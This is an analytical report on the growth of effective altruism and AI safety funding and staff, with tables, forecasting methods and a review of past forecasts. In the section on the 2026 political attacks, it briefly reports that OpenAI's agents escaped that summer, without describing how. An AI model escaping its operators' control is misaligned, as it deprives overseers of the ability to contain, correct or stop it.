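A public dataset tracks about $290 million of spending on building the movement from 2011 to June 2023, including local groups, conferences, career advice and part of the budgets of research organisations. The true total is probably $300 million to $350 million. A revision in July 2023 added missing donors, which raised the amount for 2012 to 2016 from about $4 million to $8.9 million.

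The table sets this spending against new Giving What We Can pledges, the longest yearly count of people joining.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | New pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.1 | 102 |
| 2013 | 0.7 | 117 |
| 2014 | 1.0 | 399 |
| 2015 | 2.0 | 687 |
| 2016 | 5.2 | 979 |
| 2017 | 7.6 | 920 |
| 2018 | 31.1 | 618 |
| 2019 | 17.0 | 533 |
| 2020 | 19.9 | 1,043 |
| 2021 | 51.1 | 1,231 |
| 2022 | 141.1 | 1,520 |

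New pledges rose almost tenfold between 2012 and 2016, when recruitment had very little money and volunteers did much of the work. Recruitment spending then rose sixfold in two years, and pledges fell by more than a third. After 2019 spending grew eightfold, while pledges almost tripled.

Pledges are an incomplete test, because much of the later money went to steering people into careers, especially in AI safety. According to *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth*, traffic on the movement's Reddit forum and the donations recorded in its survey grew from 2015 to 2018, but the number of survey respondents who called themselves effective altruists did not. People also take years to become engaged, so spending in 2018 may have helped produce the growth of 2020 and 2021. Growth in people can also cause growth in spending, because funders give more when more good applicants appear.

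Money alone was not enough to drive growth, and 2023 is the clearest example. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, using a broader definition that includes research into which causes to support but leaves out FTX, put spending at $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023. Funders spent 7 per cent more in 2023 than in 2021, but new pledges were down by 53 per cent.

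The evidence on recruitment into AI safety is no better. An audit of 17 training programmes found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part.

### How growth can feed itself

Money spent on recruitment can come back. Donors pay for a student group or a career adviser, some of the people they reach earn a lot or start organisations, and those people then give money or attract it. If the movement spends a share *s* of its giving on recruitment, and each dollar of that eventually brings in *m* dollars of new giving, then:

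giving in the next round = *s* × *m* × giving in this round

If a tenth of donations went on recruitment and each dollar spent that way brought in $15, giving would grow by half each round. If a round lasted ten years, that would be only 4 per cent a year. If each dollar brought in less than $10, giving would shrink each round unless new donors came from elsewhere.

The best-documented example is Bankman-Fried, who met MacAskill in 2012, when tracked spending on the movement was about $90,000 for the year. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund put $43 million into building the movement, nearly five times all tracked spending up to 2016. Much of that money had to go back to FTX's creditors.

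The example also shows why nobody can estimate *m* reliably. Giving What We Can credits itself with about $15,000 per new member, so 1,000 members would add $15 million. A single donor who matched the FTX Foundation's $160 million would add more than ten times that. The average return therefore depends on whether a group of recruits happens to include such a donor, and on whether recruitment contributed to their wealth or generosity.

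Effective altruists may also have driven the growth of AI safety by speeding up AI itself. In an October 2026 leader, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (reprinted by the Hindustan Times), *The Economist* argued that they helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers would control AI. The new companies increased competition and probably sped up AI progress, which made AI safety more urgent and created the fortunes that may now pay for it.

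### AI progress and the public turn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put human extinction caused by AI among the dangers the whole world should work to prevent, like nuclear war and pandemics. Leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

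The two shocks came close together, which helps to separate interest in AI risk from interest in effective altruism. The 2023 figures below are projections made in August of that year.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly Wikipedia views, effective altruism | 12,447 | 41,208 | 29,882 |
| Monthly Wikipedia views, AI safety and AI extinction risk | 9,916 | 9,032 | 28,252 |
| Well-rated LessWrong posts on AI | 227 | 552 | 1,113 |
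| Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund | 391 | 824 | 1,045 |

Public interest in AI risk tripled in 2023 while interest in effective altruism fell. The fall looks steeper because news about FTX had inflated the 2022 figure. If AI safety had been only a branch of the movement, interest in the two would probably have moved together. Yearly totals cannot show how much of the rise came from ChatGPT, the statement or OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March.

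The field was already growing among specialists before ChatGPT was released. The number of well-rated LessWrong posts on AI more than doubled in 2022, and nearly all of that increase came before the release. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants mainly for work on AI risk, also more than doubled that year. ChatGPT then brought in people from outside the field. Britain funded its AI taskforce within months, and the number of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences multiplied within two years.

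Philanthropic funders took longer to respond. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy gave less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2021, and its large increases came only in 2025 and 2026. The recent jump in grants required both public attention and a funder that had growing assets and had come to believe that transformative AI was close.

Olvera (2026), who is part of the effective altruism movement, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, and that the field is becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes. Most of the conference papers from 2026 have no known link to an AI safety organisation, which supports this view.

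### Is the movement funding itself?

Critics see the same loop as a fault. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement's money now mainly supports "a self-selecting, insular subculture based around the tech industry". He cites Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants of roughly $840 million, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, "overwhelmingly" AI safety, and about $150 million to global health. Davis adds that AI safety is a poor choice by the movement's own tests, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe and, with Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion, the problem is hardly neglected.

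The figures are roughly right for Coefficient Giving. They come from a website that collects published grants, so they miss some of the funder's giving, as the first version of Rubens's funding update did. But Giving What We Can estimates that about half of Coefficient Giving's money went to these risks, which gives a similar amount, around $500 million. "Overwhelmingly" is a little strong, because Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building, or 72 per cent of Davis's $490 million.

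But Coefficient Giving supplies only half of the movement's money. Across all funders, global health received about $1 billion in 2025 and all catastrophic risks combined received about $600 million. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that global health had received much more than AI for many years. That was true up to 2025 but may not be in 2026, when Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and GiveWell expects to grant about as much.

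The division between causes also shows little about who receives the money. Spending on the movement itself measures this more directly. It was $117 million in 2023 on the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research's broad definition, about a tenth of the movement's giving. Davis would presumably add AI safety groups whose staff are effective altruists. Even if all the money for catastrophic risks in 2025 had gone to insiders, that would have been 30 per cent of the total.

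The best reply to Davis is that any specialised field pays people who believe in its importance. Malaria charities employ people who care about malaria, and this isn't considered self-funding. Some of the largest recent AI safety grants also went to people who became known for work in other fields, such as the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Anthropic's investors are paying for its expected profits from selling AI, so its value doesn't show that safety is well funded. The lack of a plan for making AI safe is a more serious objection, though it could equally be a reason to pay for more research.

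The reply works less well against a narrower version of the criticism. Outsiders can count the malaria deaths that bed nets prevent, but the value of AI safety research is mostly a matter of expert judgement, and the experts, grantmakers and grantees often know one another. In 2021 most managers of the two Effective Altruism Funds for community building and the long-term future worked at organisations that got over 70 per cent of their money from Open Philanthropy. The heads of both funds later joined Open Philanthropy's staff. This doesn't prove that the managers made bad grants, but it means that few people outside this group were checking them.

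### Damaged reputation and deliberate caution

New pledges fell by 62 per cent in the year after FTX collapsed, and conference attendance and donor numbers also declined. Some of this would probably have happened without the collapse. Across a group of effective giving organisations, the number of donors had already fallen by about 7 per cent in 2022, when technology shares and cryptocurrencies were losing value. But FTX failed just before that year's December giving season, so its collapse may have caused part of the 2022 fall too.

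The movement's leaders were also not trying to make it grow quickly. In December 2022, and again in July 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism said that the number of people discovering the movement was probably already growing at a healthy rate or faster, and that it did not aim to speed up this growth. When the Centre made growth a goal for 2025, use of its programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent, according to Li and colleagues. The recovery coincided with the change of policy, but also with fading memories of FTX and growing interest in AI, so it cannot all be credited to the Centre.

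The scandal probably did most of its damage among people close to effective altruism, because few others had heard of the movement. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, an October 2023 poll, estimated that about 16 per cent of American adults would say they knew the term "effective altruism". Only about 3 per cent seemed to actually know it, or 1 per cent by a stricter test. Results from May 2022, before the collapse, were similar.

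Rethink Priorities got similar results when it surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1 to 2 per cent could describe it even loosely. The 12 per cent figure is unreliable, because 8 per cent also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Of those who did know the movement, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 per cent negatively. On the strict measure, people who had heard of FTX rated it 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. This is consistent with FTX having hurt the movement's reputation, though people who follow financial news may also differ in other ways.

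The year before, *Pulse 2024* had found opinion more divided among those who passed the strict test, with 51 per cent positive and 38 per cent negative. The apparent improvement is unreliable because 1 per cent of such a sample is only about 50 people.

### Too few people to give the money away

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, like Coefficient Giving, lacks the staff time to assess grants. Mowshowitz, one of its evaluators, spent well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still could not properly investigate every promising application.

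This constraint matters more as money grows. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a platform that lets donors use the same evaluators, in preparation for donations from people who will be able to sell their shares once AI companies go public. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that donors give on their advice, so one who guides $5 million earns $100,000. These fees should attract more evaluators, but they also reward them for recommending larger grants.

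The shortage has probably slowed AI safety more than global health, where GiveWell has expanded its research team quickly and programmes such as cash transfers need little staff time.

### The political attacks of 2026

Singer replied to the attacks on effective altruism in October 2026 with *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, in which he traces them to a series of warnings about AI. OpenAI's agents had escaped that summer. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that researchers there thought AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later, Dario Amodei called for slower development.

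President Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) describes a White House memo, first reported by Axios, that called the movement alarmist, globalist and sectarian. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern for AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

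The critics have political and financial reasons to oppose regulation. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report that the administration fears that the US will lose ground to China and that AI shares will fall. They think opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider worries about AI before those worries lead to laws. The investor David Sacks, who advises Trump, has accused groups linked to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In May 2026 Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an order that would have required a long government review of AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Sacks's firm had sold some but not all of its AI holdings. Other senior officials wanted more oversight, and Trump later signed a weaker order.

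Defenders say critics judge the whole movement by one part of it. Singer points to GiveWell's estimate that the donations it has guided will save more than 340,000 lives. Olvera argues that people who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone are a loud minority even within AI safety.

It is too early to tell whether the attacks have slowed growth, because Giving What We Can's count for August 2026 and the Rethink Priorities poll both predate them. The attacks have brought attention, and Robinson sees them as a chance to explain the movement to newly curious people. Many Americans also remain worried about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

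Harm is most likely among Republicans. Among people in the 2025 poll who had not heard of effective altruism, 50 per cent of Republicans and 67 per cent of Democrats liked the idea after reading a short description. Republicans' support had also dropped more than average since 2024. If party loyalty now widens that gap, the movement will find it harder to recruit conservatives, and AI safety groups will find it harder to work with a Republican government.

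### The eight cases compared

| Case | Main driver | Main brake | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell and Coefficient Giving | Decisions of Good Ventures, then of other large donors | Lower asset prices and Good Ventures' cuts in 2022 and 2023 | Strong, since the accounts identify the donors |
| Growth up to 2021 | Rising value of Facebook and FTX shares | Less outreach after about 2017 | Strong for money, weak for people |
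| FTX | Cryptocurrency boom and one recruited donor | Fraud and bankruptcy | Strong for money, moderate for the loss of recruits |
| Pledges, conferences and programmes | Outreach and personal contact | Damage from FTX and little effort to grow | Moderate, since several causes coincided |
| AI safety funding | Coefficient Giving's growing assets and its view of AI progress | Shortage of grantmakers | Strong for who gave, moderate for why |
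| AI safety staff and organisations | Grants, then AI progress and new government institutes | Shortage of senior researchers | Moderate |
| Training programmes | Interest in AI, and grants to train people | Too few mentors and supervised jobs | Weak for the programmes' own effect, moderate for the brake |
| AI company wealth | Value of Anthropic and OpenAI shares | Limits on selling, and pledges that donors can revoke | Strong for the wealth, weak for future giving |

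## Extrapolating the growth

Extrapolating from past funding totals means assuming that a few donors will keep making similar decisions. Counts of people are safer to extrapolate because they depend on more factors and have grown more steadily. Simple extrapolation gives a plausible 2,850 to 5,900 AI safety staff in 2030, but it also implies that Coefficient Giving will be committing an implausible $35 billion a year to the field by then.

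### Lines, exponentials and ceilings

A linear trend adds the same amount every year. If *a* is the starting value, *b* the yearly increase and *t* the number of years since the start, then:

*y* = *a* + *b* × *t*

An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor every year:

*y* = *a* × (1 + *g*)^*t*

Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line:

ln *y* = ln *a* + *t* × ln(1 + *g*)

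An analyst can therefore fit a line to the logarithms of the data and convert its slope *s* back into a growth rate, *g* = e^*s* − 1. This method uses every year's figure, while the formula used so far uses only the first and last.

The invented funder's annual grants from 2015 to 2019 were $10 million, $15 million, $30 million, $24 million and $40 million. The first-and-last formula gives growth of 41 per cent a year, and a line fitted to the logarithms of the amounts gives 38 per cent. Extended to 2024, the fitted exponential curve reaches $206 million, while a straight line fitted to the amounts themselves reaches $72 million. Five years of data are too few to show which projection is right.

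A logistic curve has a ceiling *K*, such as the number of people who could ever become interested:

*y* = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − *a*) / *a*) × e^(−*r* × *t*))

At any moment, the curve grows at the rate *r* × (1 − *y* / *K*). When *y* is 1 per cent of the ceiling *K*, the rate is 99 per cent of *r*, so growth is almost exactly exponential. Growth slows noticeably only once *y* is a substantial fraction of *K*. Each curve in the table starts at 100 people with *r* = 0.3.

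| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 50,000 | Ceiling of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 448 | 445 | 419 |
| 10 | 2,009 | 1,935 | 1,454 |
| 15 | 9,002 | 7,641 | 3,238 |
| 20 | 40,343 | 22,352 | 4,458 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by 7 per cent after five years, far less than the error in any count of AI safety staff, but they differ ninefold after 20 years.

Better software does not solve this problem. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide when the data stopped partway up the curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, says that fitted logistic curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that some researchers trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint. A deeper difficulty is that the first people to take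 up an idea may differ from those who come later. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues that early data then contain no information about the ceiling, and that fitting a logistic curve to them gives only "spurious certainty".

An apparent ceiling can be misleading. GiveWell's totals rose steeply until 2015 and then by only 5 per cent a year until 2019, like the top of a logistic curve, but the funds it raised more than tripled in the next two years.

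### How two past forecasts turned out

Vasco Grilo's *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (July 2022) fitted a straight line to the yearly AI grants of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The line rose by $9.3 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after inflation, and extending it gave $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025, more than three times the forecast.

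The two figures cover different spending. Grilo counted one category in the grants database, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". That category included governance, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, but left out much of the spending on field-building. The $351 million covers technical safety, security and field-building. The closest match to Grilo's category is probably the $324 million that the public database lists for Coefficient Giving's AI fund in 2025, which is still three times the forecast.

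Grilo fitted the line to only seven yearly totals, and it explained 42 per cent of the variation in them. The *p*-value was 0.11, meaning that if there were no trend, a slope at least this far from zero would turn up about 11 per cent of the time. Grilo read this as roughly 90 per cent confidence that grants were rising, which is a common mistake, because a *p*-value does not give the probability that a trend exists. A 90 per cent prediction interval for 2025, calculated from the published figures, runs from about $10 million to $200 million, and the actual amount was well above that range.

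In early 2025, Grilo's forecast still seemed to overestimate growth. It implied about $82 million for 2023 and $93 million for 2024, while *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counted $46 million for 2023 and, in a later update, $63.6 million for 2024. Late publication probably lowered those counts.

An exponential extrapolation would not have been much more accurate. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety were $1.19 million in 2015, and Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021) records $64.1 million for the whole category in 2021. Extending the constant annual growth rate that connects those two amounts gives about $900 million in 2025, more than two and a half times the actual amount.

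Forecasters using their own judgement missed the increase too. Charles (2021), in *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about 2025. When the question closed in May 2025, the median of 23 forecasters was $75.5 million, and the middle half of Metaculus's forecast ran from $46 million to $119 million. The median for 2030 is $142 million, and Coefficient Giving committed two and a half times that amount in August 2026 alone.

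Forecasters did better on the funder's total than on its AI grants. In the summer of 2021, their median forecast for all of its grants in 2025 was $489 million, about half of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed. Their median for AI at that time was $64 million, less than a fifth of the eventual amount. The total depends mainly on the donors' wealth and how fast they want to spend it, while the AI amount also depends on how they rank AI against other causes. Grilo's error therefore suggests that forecasters should study what a dominant funder plans and believes, because its past grants show little about either.

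McAleese's 2022 model of technical staff came much closer. Its forecast of 484 people for 2025 was 22 per cent below the 620 McAleese later counted. Removing a duplicate entry lowered the count to 604 and the error to 20 per cent.

The model's main problem was its low figure for 2022, not its growth rate of 28 per cent a year. McAleese had counted 277 technical researchers that year, but the fitted curve passed through only about 230 because the model assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero. Growth of 28 per cent a year from the actual count gives 581 people in 2025, within 4 per cent of the corrected figure.

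This near match is partly luck, since the 2025 list was broader than the earlier one. It included 143 technical staff at organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese had missed. Without them the count would be 461, and the original forecast would have been 5 per cent too high.

McAleese's forecast of organisations was much less accurate. The model projected that the number of technical organisations would grow by 14 per cent a year, from 20 in 2022 to 40 in 2029, but the 2025 list already had 66 active ones. The number of organisations is harder to predict than the number of people because small new groups appear quickly and are easy to overlook. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* assumed 28 per cent growth in all staff. Extending that growth to 2025 gives about 840 people, while McAleese counted 1,100.

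### Staff in 2030

The table extends the 2025 count of 1,100 people by five years.

| Assumption | Staff in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Linear, adding 233 people a year as in 2022–2025 | 2,270 |
| 21% a year, McAleese's fitted rate for technical staff | 2,850 |
| 26% a year, low end of the corrected range | 3,490 |
| 39% a year, high end of the corrected range | 5,710 |
| 40% a year, from the two headline counts | 5,900 |

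The corrected range is the most reasonable of these, because it allows for the organisations missing from the first list. The fitted 21 per cent is probably too low.

One way to test such projections is to work out how many recruits they require. At 40 per cent a year, staff numbers would rise by about 1,690 between 2029 and 2030. If a tenth of existing staff also left, the field would have to recruit about 2,110 people. The fellowships of 2026 will produce roughly 1,840 different people, so even if all of them got jobs, the programmes would have to grow or the field would need other recruits. At 21 per cent a year, the field would need about 730 recruits, equal to 40 per cent of the number of 2026 fellows.

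The faster path is therefore possible, but it requires more training places and many more people who can supervise newcomers. Funding has grown enough since 2025 to pay for both. But hiring managers expect AI to take over routine research within a few years, which could slow hiring however much money the field has.

### Money in 2030

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. That is growth of 144 per cent a year, or a doubling every nine months. If its commitments kept growing at this rate for another four years, they would reach:

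$1 billion × 2.44^4 = $35 billion

The result depends almost entirely on the years chosen.

| Basis for the trend | Yearly growth | Commitments in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2024–2026 | $416 million | $2.7 billion |
| Exponential, 2014–2026, mixed definitions | 70% | $8 billion |
| Exponential, 2024–2025 | 109% | $19 billion |
| Exponential, 2024–2026 | 144% | $35 billion |
| Exponential, 2025–2026 | 185% | $66 billion |

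The highest figure is 25 times the lowest. With growth of 144 per cent a year, Coefficient Giving would commit $58 billion to AI safety between 2027 and 2030. That is more than two and a half times its main donors' commitment as of 2021, which Todd valued at $22.5 billion.

The same calculation has already failed badly for GiveWell. The money it raised grew by 82 per cent a year between 2019 and 2021, also a two-year period. At that rate it would have raised $6.6 billion in 2025, but it raised $616 million.

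### Limiting a flow by the stock behind it

The $35 billion is nearly as much as Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year for all causes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. To reach $35 billion, AI safety would need 96 per cent of that money or another source of similar size. By 2031 the trend would reach $86 billion, more than twice Ransohoff's estimate.

An exponential fitted to yearly grants has no such limit built in. A better forecast starts from the wealth available:

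yearly giving to a cause = assets × payout rate × share for that cause

All three terms are uncertain, but the payout rate and the share cannot keep doubling. Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) uses a payout rate of 10 per cent because foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 per cent. However, 17 of the 40 largest American foundations averaged less than 5 per cent over five years, according to FoundationMark research cited in Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026). Ransohoff calls the result "target" spending, which donors will reach only if they find enough projects they like.

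At Anthropic's listing price, these three groups of donors have about $378 billion. The table uses assumed shares to show what AI safety would receive each year, in billions of dollars.

| Payout rate | 5% to AI safety | 10% to AI safety | 20% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Adding the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving already expects to commit gives a total of $1.3–8.6 billion a year. If the new donors' assets halved or doubled by 2030, the range would widen to about $1.1–16 billion. Even the top of that range is less than half the exponential projection.

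*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) presents a more detailed model of this kind, which also allows for when donors can sell their shares. In its central case, yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays almost flat until 2035, a pattern that a smooth curve would miss.

The model sets a separate limit on how much money the field can use well. That limit is $0.92 billion in 2028, so about $20 billion would build up unspent by 2032. The field could use the full amount from 2033, but only if its capacity grew by about 49 per cent a year, faster than staff numbers probably grew between 2022 and 2025.

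Some of the model's inputs are already out of date. It puts the field's 2025 funding at $0.22 billion, although Coefficient Giving alone committed $0.35 billion. It also values the Anthropic founders' pledge at $78 billion, but the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price and about $170 billion on 4 December. In the model, AI safety receives 4.7 per cent of the founders' pool each year and 1.4 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's. With the newer valuations, those percentages give $8 billion to $11 billion a year instead of $6.84 billion. Outdated asset values are easy to replace, though, which is an advantage over using a fitted growth rate.

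The largest remaining uncertainty is how quickly donors will act. Rob Reich said in the Asterisk debate that Ransohoff's estimate could be a radical overestimate or underestimate. When asked how large Coefficient Giving might become, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "we have basically no idea what the future would bring" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

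### Checking money against people

Dividing projected funding by projected staff shows whether the two projections are compatible. The large AI companies and government bodies on McAleese's lists employ about 245 of the 1,093 people. The other 850 or so depend mainly on grants, universities or investors. The table compares the size of this second group with the funding that Manifund and Coefficient Giving report or expect. The table uses growth rates for the group of 26 to 39 per cent in 2026, and 21 to 40 per cent a year in the projection to 2030.

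| Year | Funding committed | People | Funding per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $510 million | 850 | $600,000 |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | 1,070–1,180 | $1.6–1.7 million |
| 2030, at 144% a year | $35 billion | 2,200–4,600 | $8–16 million |

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that an AI safety researcher costs an employer $300,000 to $600,000 a year, or about twice their salary. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. The 2025 figure for money per person is at the top of the estimated range, so the estimates of money and people are roughly consistent.

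Funding per person in 2026 is more than two and a half times the upper estimate of cost per person. Multi-year grants explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's grant, for example, comes to about $23 million a year and will help it roughly triple its capacity. If that means going from the 25 staff on McAleese's lists to 75, the grant would provide about $300,000 a year for each. The rest of the gap must come from larger computing budgets, faster hiring than McAleese's trend, or money that recipients will spend later.

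None of these explanations can account for a gap as large as the one for 2030. At $600,000 each, $35 billion would employ about 59,000 people. Employing 2,200 to 4,600 people would cost $0.7 billion to $2.8 billion at the estimated range of costs, or up to $4.6 billion at $1 million each, which is what Redwood's ratio implies for a salary of $300,000. Given these figures and the limit from donors' assets, spending of about $1 billion to $5 billion in 2030 seems most likely. Very large purchases of computing power could push it higher without any more staff.

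### Why a few large donors make the rate fragile

Fitting a growth rate works best when a total combines many small decisions, because the unusual ones then tend to cancel out. Suppose each donor's giving typically varies by *v* from one year to the next, independently of the others. The total then varies by:

*v* × √(sum of each donor's share squared)

With 1,000 equal donors and *v* = 50 per cent, the total varies by less than 2 per cent. With the donor shares in Manifund's November forecast of AI safety funding for 2026, it varies by 29 per cent, about as much as it would with three equal donors. The equivalent number of donors in 2025 was two.

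Even a count of three is too high, because the donors are not independent. Dustin Moskovitz's money, for example, reaches the field through both Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons. The Next Web points out that much of the new money depends on the value of AI companies, so several donors could cut back at the same time.

A few large grants add to the problem, because whether one falls in December or January can change a year's growth rate. Up to 2023, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but the average was $1.67 million. Grilo tested the grant sizes and found that they could follow a lognormal distribution, in which most grants are small and a few are very large.

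The cause of growth can also change from year to year. Through 2025, Coefficient Giving's AI funding grew mainly because it made more grants. It made 189 in 2025 alone, compared with the 107 that Grilo found for the whole period up to mid-2022. The average grant size hardly changed until 2026, when larger grants became the main cause of growth.

Forecasts over a few months are unreliable for the same reasons. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving's plans implied giving about $1.6 billion to all causes in 2026, but by September it was on track for $2 billion. Between the summer and November editions of Manifund's bulletin, the 2026 forecast for Lightcone Commons rose from $20 million to $45 million, while that for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million. The total rose only from about $1.78 billion to about $1.85 billion, because the revisions partly cancelled out and the later edition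 added a new funder.

### A better way to measure growth

Better yearly data would improve these projections more than a better curve. The most useful step would be to ask a fixed panel of organisations every year how many people each employs on AI safety. Researchers would keep closed organisations in the panel with a staff of zero and record new ones separately in the year they open. On McAleese's lists, technical organisations that already appeared in 2022 grew by only about 4 per cent a year. Organisations founded later had 238 staff by 2025, so a panel without newcomers would miss most of the growth.

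The survey should also count people who enter and leave the field, and ignore moves between organisations within it:

growth rate = (people entering − people leaving) / staff at the start

Suppose a field of 1,100 people grows by 30 per cent. It may have gained 440 people and lost 110, or gained 660 and lost 330. If recruitment then halved and the number leaving stayed the same, the field would still add 110 people in the first case but would stop growing in the second.

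For people outside known organisations, researchers could use capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. It compares two lists made independently:

estimated total = people on list A × people on list B / people on both

For example, list A might contain 1,100 staff of AI safety organisations, and list B might contain 800 authors of safety papers. If 220 people appear on both, the estimated total is 4,000. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. If well-known researchers are more likely to appear on both, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

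David Moss's count of effective altruists used the same logic, with the survey as one list and the Forum's members as the other. Using Giving What We Can's members instead would have more than doubled his total. Comparing three or more lists would help to reveal such differences.

Recipients' accounts are a better source of data on money than funders' announcements. They show what organisations spent each year, and they avoid double counting when one funder gives through another, if researchers leave out grants that recipients pass on. Accounts are published late, so a separate series of new commitments is still useful as an early sign of future spending.

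Researchers should also adjust amounts of money for inflation, preferably with an index of researchers' wages. At 2 per cent inflation, GiveWell's growth of 5 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019 falls to about 3 per cent, while Coefficient Giving's growth of 144 per cent falls only to 139 per cent. Inflation matters most for deciding whether a slow-growing series is growing at all. Forecasts also need an inflation assumption. Grilo assumed 1.75 per cent a year, but American prices rose by nearly a quarter between 2020 and 2025. Using the actual rate would have raised the forecast from $105 million to about $120 million, which would have corrected only a small part of its error.

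Every projection should give a range that covers uncertainty about the starting point as well as the growth rate. When 80,000 Hours estimated technical staff in 2022, its three methods gave averages of 196, 267 and 580. It now thinks that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. If the true number in 2025 was 3,000, growth of 21 to 40 per cent a year would give 7,800 to 16,100 people in 2030, instead of 2,850 to 5,900.
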